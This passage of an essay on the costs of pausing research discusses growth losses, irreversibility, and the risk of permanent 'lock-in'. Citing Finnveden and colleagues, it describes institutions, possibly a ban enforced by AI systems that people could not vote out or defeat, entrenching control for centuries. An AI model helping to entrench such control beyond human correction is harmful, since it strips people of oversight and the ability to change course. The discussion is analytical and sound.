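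A temporary halt still does harm. If technology would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a 20-year pause leaves it about a third lower than it would have been, and research then continues 20 years behind schedule. Resuming research also cannot help people who died during the pause of diseases that it would otherwise have cured.

Nobody could reverse human extinction, and people might never be able to end a ban enforced by AI systems that they could not vote out or defeat. A temporary halt could also become permanent gradually, perhaps with no single date on which people lost the ability to change course. Finnveden and colleagues explain that an institution could first secure itself for a few decades, use that time to build more reliable AI systems, and then extend its control for centuries, so it need not be stable for millions of years from the start.

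The chance of lock-in also adds up over time. If a society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanent state, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. That state would not necessarily include a ban on research. Finnveden and colleagues think institutions could be made to resist all change except from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also imagine a libertarian group using the same methods to protect individual freedom permanently, which would make it harder for any later government to stop research.
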